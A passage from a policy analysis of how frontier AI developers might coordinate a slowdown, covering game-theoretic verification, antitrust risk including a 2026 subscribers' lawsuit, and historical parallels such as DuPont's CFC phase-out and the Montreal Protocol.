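Developers need less trust in their rivals to adopt milder restraint. Dario Amodei argued in September that slowing AI's self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If that is right, a developer that slows down alone loses less than one that stops alone. If its payoff in the assurance game is 1 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice once the rival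 is more than 50% likely to join in. Amodei still expected governments to find such a speed limit harder to negotiate than either a ban on using AI to make biological weapons or joint testing before release.

### When cheating pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races alone gets 5. If *p* is the probability that its rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Racing is worth more for every possible value of *p*, so no amount of trust in the rival makes restraint the better choice. Even a developer that is certain its rival will hold back gets 5 by racing and only 4 by keeping the deal.

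The risk of being caught can change this result. Suppose the rival keeps the deal unless it discovers cheating, in which case it starts racing too and both get 2. If the rival catches and answers cheating with probability *q*, a developer that cheats can expect 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 5 − 3*q*. This is less than the 4 it would get by keeping the deal when *q* is greater than one-third. Even a verification scheme that missed half of all violations would therefore deter a developer with these payoffs.

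The one-third figure depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 10, the rival would have to catch and respond to cheating more than three-quarters of the time. The response also has to be quick. If a cheater still gets 3 after being caught, because it has already built up a lead, the required rate rises from one-third to one-half. Reporting a secret training run a year late would therefore do little to deter cheating.

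The analysis so far assumes that the rival intends to keep the deal. Verification also helps a developer that doubts this, because if it restrains itself and catches the rival cheating, it can resume racing and get 2 instead of 0. Taking both effects into account, restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than 2(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*).

| Chance that cheating is caught and answered | How likely the rival must be to restrain itself |
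|---|---|
| One-third | Even certainty is not quite enough |
| One-half | More than 67% |
| Two-thirds | More than 40% |
| Four-fifths | More than 22% |

With good enough verification, developers that hardly trust each other can make a deal. This supports Anthropic's decision to make verification a condition of its pledge. But Anthropic warned that even detecting violations, a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies subject to arms control. It noted that countries took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and said there isn't that much time to do the same for AI.

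### Which game the developers are playing

Axios called the slowdown a classic prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic similarly said that the incentive to defect quietly was enormous and that whoever continued while others paused could take the lead. Investors add to that incentive. According to Axios, about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI in July 2026.

Some people inside the companies describe a situation closer to the assurance game. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the July employee statement, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Someone who believes this would see little gain in setting it off first. What a company expects to gain by racing alone therefore depends partly on how dangerous its leaders think the technology is. Convincing evidence of danger could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a belief that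 the danger is exaggerated could do the reverse.

Past behaviour does not show whether developers face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow, which is how cooperation fails in an assurance game. But developers in a prisoner's dilemma would not have paused either, even if they had been certain that the others would.

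Planning for the prisoner's dilemma is safer because developers may face different incentives. One developer that expects to gain a lot by racing while the others hold back is enough to make the others nervous. Verification designed for that developer would also reassure the rest.

### Where governments are needed

If the developers are in an assurance game, they may need little more from governments than permission to talk to one another. They have to convince one another that they will hold back, which they can do with costly signals and outside evaluators.

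In a prisoner's dilemma, someone also has to detect cheating and respond to it. Private evaluators could detect some of it. The companies' own responses are crude, though, because if one company cheats and the others respond by racing, the slowdown is over. A government can punish the cheater and keep the slowdown going. Suppose it fines any developer that races, and always collects. A fine worth 1.5 points cuts the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3.5, so nobody gains by cheating a partner that holds back. But if the rival races, racing is still slightly better than holding back (0.5 against 0). Once the fine exceeds 2, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does, so the developers no longer have to trust one another.

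A government can enforce such a pledge only against companies it can fine. Anthropic's pledge depends on what developers in several countries do, and no single government can fine them all. A pledge that depends on foreign rivals therefore needs either their voluntary cooperation or an agreement between states, and voluntary cooperation is least reliable when the temptation to cheat is strongest. How long American developers could hold back without Chinese participation depends on the size of the American lead.

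### Why a joint slowdown may count as collusion

Even letting the companies talk has proved difficult. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and an agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like one.

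The voluntary version of coordinated pausing carries little legal risk because each company pauses on its own, without an agreement. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. Felstead considers the version with a shared auditor easier to defend, since no developer signs anything with a competitor. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products, and a court might treat the separate contracts as an agreement between competitors.

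Firm commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties for defection make a pause more likely to hold, but they also make it easier to prosecute, because they would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague public endorsement is legally safer but does little to reassure a rival. A general counsel who worries about liability will therefore tend to remove the clauses that would make the pledge credible.

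The companies could argue that their purpose is safety, but this defence has failed before. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

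Felstead thinks frontier AI might fare better, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not the companies' customers. That argument seems reasonable, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to test it. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. The risk may also discourage less drastic cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources among the things companies might avoid.

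### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI endorsed pacing, subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in Northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

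The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Huamani reports that they trace the alleged agreement to the July employee statement because senior staff from several developers signed it.

The claim that there was an agreement is probably the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. The leaders' public endorsements on 12 September set no common speed, date or limit, and the July statement asked the government to act. The plaintiffs do have some evidence. Sam Altman told reporters in July that OpenAI helped to shape the wording of the employee statement, according to Axios. Three days after the September endorsements, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address AI safety, according to Claims Journal's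 *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But working together on safety falls short of agreeing to develop models more slowly. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that they lost anything, because METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

News coverage up to early December 2026 reported no ruling in the case. The suit may well fail, but a few public statements were enough to get four companies sued. That may lead company lawyers to advise against making pledges more specific.

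### A waiver, guidance or a law

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his September essay, which asked the government to mediate safety talks between developers "or at least enable" them. He wrote that officials would not have to take part, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work.

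The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Altman is right that most safety work needs no cooperation between competitors. OpenAI can admit outside evaluators, test its own models and even slow its training on its own. But Amodei also wanted the leading developers to establish limits on the rate of AI progress. Conditional pledges are about this kind of limit, which does need cooperation and carries the greatest legal risk.

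The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law may leave more room for coordination than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. He points to several existing avenues that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. This is encouraging for joint testing, but it doesn't mean that competitors could safely agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

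The request for a waiver met opposition in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October, the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by leading companies to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Law360 described AI companies as seeking a broad exemption from Congress and federal regulators, much more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also called the request a ruse, but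 accepted that safety talks should take place and proposed a way to structure them.

A company that sincerely wanted to slow down but feared being overtaken would ask both for rules that bind everyone and for permission to coordinate until those rules arrived, so the two requests are not contradictory. Ferguson's suspicion is still understandable, because a would-be cartel might ask for the same things. The scope of the request is a better guide to its purpose. A cartel would have little use for permission to discuss test results with officials in the room, but would find a general licence to agree on release dates very useful.

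For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated explicitly without one.

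The experts disagreed about whether courts could take safety into account. One was confident that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that weighing safety against lost competition might conflict with the *Professional Engineers* decision and would require agencies to make judgments outside their expertise. If the second expert is right, a joint pause could be illegal even if it were well designed and good for the world.

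Several respondents suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the department and the FTC were already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. Guidance would be quicker than legislation and easier to correct, and companies could share test results or use a common auditor with less legal risk. But it covers only what federal enforcers plan to do, so a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped the private subscribers who brought the September lawsuit.

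One of the Chamber's experts rejected an exemption for a different reason, arguing that the government should regulate frontier AI in advance because the major developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public. Felstead also regards legislation as the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed specified capability thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The law could also provide the trigger, judge and penalty that Anthropic's statement lacks. It would not cover developers abroad, so American companies would still have to ask what foreign rivals were doing.

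## How companies' changed interests alter what governments can accept

A law that made developers stop at set thresholds would need a majority in Congress, and a treaty with the same limits would normally need two-thirds of the Senate. Companies can make those votes easier or harder to win, and a government may be able to sign a deal only after an industry's interests have changed. The best-documented example is the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The largest producer of the gases that deplete the layer opposed controls for a decade, then accepted a limit and finally called for a complete phase-out.

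### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At the international level, negotiators reach a tentative deal. At the domestic level, the people whose consent they need accept or reject it as it stands, because any amendment would reopen the talks. Putnam called this second step ratification, even when nobody votes. A trade union that refuses to cooperate with an austerity programme has in effect refused to ratify it, and an army or a ministry can do the same in a country that is not a democracy.

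Two governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both of their win-sets, the ranges of deals acceptable at home. Suppose they are negotiating a cut in the production of some chemical. The keener country would reject any cut below 40%. In the reluctant country, the chemical industry can block any cut above 20%, so the win-sets do not overlap and the talks fail. If the industry then decides it can accept cuts of up to 60%, both countries could approve any cut between 40% and 60%.

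However, a larger win-set also weakens a government's bargaining position. Once the keener country knows that the reluctant one could accept 60%, it has less reason to settle for 40%. If the reluctant country's industry would tolerate no more than 45%, its negotiator could truthfully say so and get a milder deal. Putnam notes that American diplomats used the Senate in this way during the Panama Canal talks, warning that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. A government that wants to drive a hard bargain may therefore be unhappy when its own companies announce how much restraint they could accept.

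Companies matter in ratification because they have a lot at stake. Most voters ignore a treaty on industrial chemicals, but the producers follow it closely, and Putnam expects those most affected by a deal to have special influence over whether it is ratified. How companies use that influence depends on what would happen without a deal. An industry loses nothing by opposing a treaty if the alternative is business as usual, but it may prefer the treaty if the alternative is a strict law at home.

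A treaty can also impose the same burden on an industry's foreign competitors, which its own legislature cannot do. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage, in which an international deal creates an option that did not exist in domestic politics, and some opponents change sides without changing what they want. His main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and President Carter promised to free American oil prices. In each government, a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it adopted alone.

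### DuPont and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1986

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans because these gases are cheap, do not burn and are barely toxic. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. At the time, DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

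DuPont responded by promising, in newspaper advertisements and testimony to Congress, to stop making these compounds if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone (Smith 1998, *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*). Accounts differ on whether it first made this pledge in 1974 or 1975, but its chairman later called it a 1975 commitment. DuPont did not define reputable evidence or name anyone else to judge it. At the same time, it was asking Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research.

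Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) records that American agencies banned CFCs as spray propellants in March 1978. Most European governments rejected this approach, so European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other American producers lost about 20% of the world market as a result. Their surplus factories kept CFC prices from rising in real terms for more than a decade.

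When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend CFC controls to other uses, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. Its chairman, Richard Barnett, later wrote in an EPA magazine (1986) that one of its goals was to settle the matter internationally and prevent American rules that would harm US industry and help its foreign competitors. The alliance was thus asking for international rules years before it accepted that any were necessary, and at that stage the request mainly served to delay domestic ones.

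The pressure then eased. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, which were too toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs remained legal.

In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Nobody yet knew whether CFCs were the cause, but the "ozone hole" revived public alarm, and by then CFC production was growing again. EPA officials argued that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. Since 1977, the Clean Air Act had let the agency regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, so it could act without proof of harm. The alliance's director and Joe Steed, the environmental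 manager of DuPont's CFC division, concluded that strict American rules were certain to follow unless the industry acted first.

In September 1986, the alliance endorsed a negotiated global limit on the growth of CFC production capacity, and DuPont followed with its own position statement. Neither asked for a cut. DuPont wrote that it would be prudent to limit worldwide emissions while research continued, and that only joint action by countries would work, partly because controls raised questions of trade and economic fairness. It thought that substitutes could be on the market in about five years if the necessary incentives existed.

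### From the Montreal Protocol to the phase-out

Formal negotiations began three months later. The American chief negotiator, Richard Benedick, described them to the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005). The European Community was the main opponent of controls, and its position rested largely on the claims of a few companies, including Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and West Germany's Hoechst. Company executives sat on official delegations, and Benedick's team once found an official Community instruction on Atochem's letterhead.

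The shift in American industry widened the range of agreements the United States could accept, but the United States was already the keener side, and the limit on a deal was what Europeans would accept. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes and wanted to use a treaty against them. They reluctantly agreed to limits on production, but only at levels that left room for growth.

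Industry acceptance did help to protect the American position at home. *Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (Bledsoe, 1987), a White House memorandum, shows that in May 1987 the government was still deciding what to ask for and its agencies disagreed. Some officials tried to reverse the policy and have Benedick dismissed. They belittled the danger, suggesting that people could wear hats and sunglasses. Benedick recalls that American industry stayed conspicuously out of this campaign. President Reagan then decided in favour of strong controls, a decision that would probably have been harder if an alliance of some 500 companies had lobbied against it.

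American companies also cared how the treaty treated outsiders. DuPont's support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no competitive advantage. Days before the final session, the US government demanded that the treaty take effect only once all producing countries had approved it, citing the need to protect against unfair competition, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The final text required ratification by eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. It also banned imports of CFCs from countries that stayed out, so that outsiders could not take over the markets that members had given up.

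Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve production of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* quoted a DuPont spokeswoman as saying the cuts were unnecessary because there was no imminent hazard. She expected substitutes to take five to seven years and to cost two to five times as much as CFCs.

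Early in 1988, three senators reminded DuPont of its earlier promise to stop producing CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile account from Greenpeace, he stood by the commitment but refused to act on it, since "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March, an international panel whose only industry member was a DuPont scientist reported that ozone had already declined over heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would aim for a total phase-out.

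DuPont officials denied that the senators' letter had affected the decision. But the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* noted that when they toured the Senate to explain the decision, they skipped Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter. Bills that went beyond the Montreal cuts were already before Congress.

The phase-out announcement had its effect when governments later revised the protocol. It came too late to help US ratification, which the Senate had already approved unanimously. The mechanism is easiest to see in Europe. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988 and brought its target forward to 1995 in April 1989. West Germany's only other producer adopted the same date. Both companies asked their government to seek matching cuts across Europe so that they would compete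 on equal terms.

The West German government then pressed the rest of the Community to move faster. Britain, France and Spain held out for 2000, and the Community settled on a phase-out by that year. The next day, President Bush announced the same goal for the United States, provided safe substitutes were available. In London in June 1990, the parties to the protocol agreed to a full phase-out by 2000. They also set up a fund to help developing countries, which had threatened to stay out. In this round, changed interests widened the win-set on the reluctant side, and the treaty changed soon after.

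Companies that bought CFCs also became less of an obstacle to a ban, because those that no longer needed the chemicals had less reason to lobby against it. European makers of spray cans switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the substitutes chemical companies wanted to sell them. Electronics companies had insisted that they could not clean circuit boards without the solvent CFC-113, but they found ways to do so within a few years. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, according to Falkner.

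### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that during the week of the 1988 decision nobody had discussed how a phase-out would affect the company's finances. Benedick's account is broadly compatible with this, since he calls science indispensable to the treaty's success and describes American industry as more pragmatic than ideological.

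Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont mainly pursued its economic interests. Ordinary CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, well above the estimate DuPont gave in 1987. Only a few large companies could make them. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were available, so governments had to create the new market. CFCs were also a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, which limited resistance from buyers. In their account, nobody had to discuss money in March 1988 because the company had already chosen its direction in 1986.

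DuPont's research spending suggests that profit explains what the company did in 1988 better than what it did in 1986. If DuPont had been planning in 1986 to win a new market, it should have invested heavily before its rivals did. Smith found that it spent less than half its usual share of sales on substitute research until after governments had signed the protocol. Falkner reports that spending then rose to more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. Fear of strict American rules seems to have been the stronger motive in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe also report this fear, and add that DuPont preferred a weakened international regime to a faster phase-out at home.

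Whatever its motives, DuPont could afford to change course, since CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, only 2% of its sales. The new business was less lucrative than it had hoped, because many customers switched to other technologies and Congress taxed the windfall from the remaining CFCs and restricted some substitutes.

Scholars also disagree about how much the company's choices mattered. Falkner argues that DuPont broke up a united business front twice, in 1986 and 1988, and that after the Montreal meeting corporate decisions did more than politics or science to make a full phase-out thinkable. Governments had no research programmes of their own, so they depended on companies to tell them what was feasible. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to expert assessment. Official scientific assessments left less to dispute, and the treaty's technical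 panels, which included industry engineers, then showed governments how far they could cut.

Parson's and Falkner's explanations are fairly compatible, because the panels were useful largely for bringing companies' technical knowledge into the negotiations. But Falkner probably goes too far in ranking corporate decisions above science. DuPont rejected the step eleven days before the panel's report, then reversed itself nine days after it. The company had no evident reason other than the report to change its position that month.

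The 1975 pledge did little to bring about the treaty. DuPont led the opposition to further controls for the next ten years without technically breaking its word, because it could always say that the evidence was not yet good enough. The senators used the pledge to embarrass the company in 1988, but they could do so only after the science and the company's interests had both changed.

### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

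Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that replaced CFCs, do not damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In September 2014, the Obama White House announced promises by chemical producers, equipment makers and retailers to make or use fewer HFCs. DuPont and Honeywell, which both took part, had already developed replacements that warm the climate far less. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. Most developed countries agreed to cut them by 85% by 2036.

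Governments were already pursuing such an amendment before the companies made these promises. The United States, Canada and Mexico had proposed one in 2009, and Presidents Obama and Xi had agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs. The White House also brokered the companies' pledge, though it may still have helped American diplomats argue that cuts were feasible.

The companies' interests probably mattered more after Kigali, when the deal still needed acceptance at home. Two other manufacturers, Mexichem and Arkema, challenged American rules against HFCs, and in 2017 a court struck down part of the rules. Honeywell and Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerants business, had defended the rules alongside the government. Producers then lobbied for a new law, and Congress passed one in December 2020, weeks after President Trump withdrew the country from the Paris climate agreement.

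The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than the two-thirds it needed. Twenty-one Republicans voted for it, and that many probably wouldn't have supported a climate treaty that American manufacturers opposed. The vote is the clearest evidence in the three cases that an industry can widen the range of agreements its country could ratify, although it concerns the industry's lobbying and patents more than its 2014 pledges.

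### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Inspectors therefore needed access to private chemical plants to verify a ban. The companies worried about the expense and about inspectors learning their trade secrets, though they did not stand to lose a product. At a 1989 conference held by the Australian government in Canberra, industry representatives from many countries endorsed a ban and offered to help with the negotiations. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, helped design inspections that its members could tolerate.

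Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the American association then campaigned for the Senate to approve it. The association had a commercial reason, since the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. It warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. In Putnam's terms, the trade restrictions had made the absence of an agreement expensive for the industry. The Montreal Protocol's ban on imports from non-members worked similarly.

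The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than necessary. Opponents said that inspections would harm American business, but this was hard to argue when the largest chemical companies wanted the treaty. The companies' support was not the only reason it passed. President Clinton had accepted a long list of conditions, and Bob Dole, the Republican he had defeated in 1996, endorsed the treaty the day before the vote. Companies also did not create the demand for a ban, since the Reagan administration had presented a draft treaty in 1984.

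### Which of the enabling conditions AI has

Five conditions helped companies to accept binding rules in these cases, although not every case had all five.

| Condition | CFCs | HFCs | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute product | Expected within years, at a higher price | Leading producers already had one | Unnecessary, because peaceful sales could continue |
| Few producers | A handful of large companies | A handful of large companies | No, many plants handled relevant chemicals |
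| Measurable output | Tonnes produced and traded | Tonnes, weighted by warming effect | Declared stocks and plants, open to inspection |
| A credible threat of domestic law | Strong in the United States from 1986 | American rules from 2015 | Weak |
| Gains from common rules | Equal limits on European rivals | A larger market for new refrigerants | Continued access to export markets |

Frontier AI lacks a substitute product. DuPont could offer a refrigerator maker a different gas, but a developer that gives up its next model can offer customers only the current one. Advanced models are also nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas CFCs made up 2% of DuPont's sales and 0.5% of Hoechst's. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, is closer to DuPont's position. Safety measures can partly serve as a substitute. A developer that already admits outside evaluators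 would lose less than its rivals from a law that required them, which may be one reason Anthropic wants such a law.

The number of producers is more favourable to an agreement, since only a few companies build the most capable models. But membership of this group is less stable than it was in the chemical industry. As algorithms improve, companies that cannot afford to build a dangerous model today may be able to in a few years. An agreement among today's leaders would soon have to include many more companies.

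Regulators could measure CFCs in tonnes, and the producers had set up a reliable reporting system through their trade association before the treaty existed. The nearest equivalent in AI is training computation, which inspectors could measure if they had access to the data centres. But governments care mainly about what a model can do, and the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. Even METR, with staff inside Anthropic, could only estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

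American AI developers faced a less certain threat of domestic law in 2026 than DuPont did in 1986. DuPont knew that the EPA had the legal power to restrict CFCs and officials who wanted to use it. Senator Sanders had proposed a ban and states planned compulsory audits, but the president was reluctant to add guardrails. A company that expects no law at home has little to gain from a treaty, and OpenAI's efforts to weaken state audit rules suggest that it still thought it could avoid some of those rules.

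Developers could gain much from common rules, since each says it fears being overtaken if it slows down alone. American CFC producers were in a similar position after 1978, when they had lost business to Europeans who faced no ban. But imports from countries outside an agreement would be harder to block for AI than for CFCs, because customs officers can stop a tank of gas but not a model downloaded over the internet. Restricting exports of advanced chips to those countries is a more promising penalty, although it works only as long as they cannot make comparable chips themselves.

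A change in American companies' positions does not directly widen the range of agreements Beijing can accept. The ozone treaty became much stronger after Hoechst and the West German government changed their positions, because Europe had been the reluctant side. On pacing AI development, both the American and Chinese governments are reluctant. Restraint by American developers could make it easier for Washington to accept a limit, but Chinese developers and the officials who support them would also have to come to see a limit as in their interest.

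These obstacles are much smaller for agreements that leave the main product alone. A ban on helping people make biological weapons resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention because developers could keep selling their models for every other use and would need no substitute. Common rules for reporting incidents would also be a relatively small burden. But a limit on how fast capabilities grow would require OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back the product they depend on with nothing to replace it, which none of the chemical companies had to do.

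## How company rules become the text of international rules

Companies can also influence an agreement by supplying its wording, even when they don't change anyone's goals. Officials who have decided to regulate something still have to settle definitions, limits and procedures, and a company that already follows written rules has some ready. Oil companies, diamond traders and airlines each published rules before governments had finished theirs. The texts on AI that companies and governments issued between 2023 and 2025 are similar enough to compare sentence by sentence.

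### From a company policy to a forum of states

A private rule usually begins as a draft of a company's internal policy, such as one on when to test a model. To write it, the company must decide what counts as a test and who carries it out. Applying the rule then exposes mistakes and shows officials what compliance costs. If a government likes the result, it may endorse the rule, write it into contracts or pass it as law. It can then propose the rule to other states in a forum such as the G7, where amending an existing text is much easier than writing a new one.

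The text of a company's rules changes on its way into an international agreement. Companies draft with their own business in mind, and governments add subjects that matter to their voters and soften terms that a partner will not accept. Rules also skip steps or move in the opposite direction, from a draft treaty into a company's policy.

*Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), a study of environmental governance by the political scientist Jessica Green, examines when private rules gain influence. Green expects states to delegate tasks to private bodies when powerful states agree on what they want and an established international organisation can supervise the work. When states disagree and no organisation is clearly in charge, private bodies are more likely to write rules without being asked and persuade others to follow them, which Green calls entrepreneurial authority. Either way, the private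 body must offer something that governments lack, such as expertise.

Green's main example of entrepreneurial authority is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for companies to count their emissions. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development published it in 2001. Governments had agreed how to count a country's emissions but had no common method for a company's. The International Organization for Standardization later based a standard on the protocol, and public reporting programmes adopted it. By then many companies were using it, so a government that created its own method would have made their figures harder to compare.

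AI looked similar in 2023. Governments disagreed about regulation, no international organisation was in charge, and companies held much of the expertise. But Green's theory is better at explaining why private rules arise than at predicting which of their clauses states will copy. The older cases show that which clauses states copy depends on what governments were already drafting.

### Tanker owners and oil spills

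In March 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil on British and French coasts. The UN's shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization, set up a legal committee to draft a liability treaty. In January 1969, while the committee was still drafting, seven oil companies signed the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP). Owners promised to repay governments for clean-up costs unless they could prove they had not been negligent. They would pay up to $100 per ton of the ship's size, with a maximum of $10 million per spill.

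Governments adopted the Civil Liability Convention that November. Like TOVALOP, it made the ship's owner responsible and capped payments according to the ship's size. These similarities are poor evidence that governments copied TOVALOP, since shipping law had long limited owners' liability by tonnage. The treaty was also much stricter. Owners had to pay even if they had not been negligent, with narrow exceptions such as acts of war. Fishermen and hotel owners could claim, not only governments. The limit per ton was about a third higher, and tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil needed insurance.

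The same conference called for a fund to cover damage above the owner's limit. Oil companies again acted first, signing a contract known as CRISTAL in January 1971. Under it, cargo owners would top up compensation to a total of $30 million per spill. The Fund Convention of December 1971 imposed a levy on companies that received large amounts of oil by sea and capped compensation at 450 million gold francs, also worth about $30 million. The matching ceilings suggest that the two groups of drafters knew each other's plans, but governments had asked for a fund over a year before the companies signed CRISTAL.

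The treaties took effect only in 1975 and 1978, and the private schemes paid claims in the meantime. In 1978, tanker owners revised TOVALOP to bring it closer to the convention, so the clearest copying in this case went from the treaty to the company rules. Still, the private schemes gave insurers and claims handlers years of practice with this kind of compensation before the treaties applied. The industry ended both schemes in 1997.

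### Diamond traders and the Kimberley Process

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for weapons by selling rough diamonds. Campaigners publicised the trade, and the industry feared a consumer boycott. On 19 July 2000, diamond traders and manufacturers meeting in Antwerp passed a resolution that proposed worldwide controls. Exporting countries would seal and certify parcels of rough diamonds, and importing countries would turn away any parcel without a seal. Traders who knowingly handled conflict diamonds would be expelled from the industry's exchanges.

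Governments had begun to act before the industry passed its resolution in Antwerp. The UN Security Council had banned uncertified diamonds from Angola in 1998 and from Sierra Leone two weeks before the Antwerp meeting. Southern African producing countries had met in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000 to discuss how to stop the trade. The resolution therefore cannot explain why governments acted or why they chose certificates.

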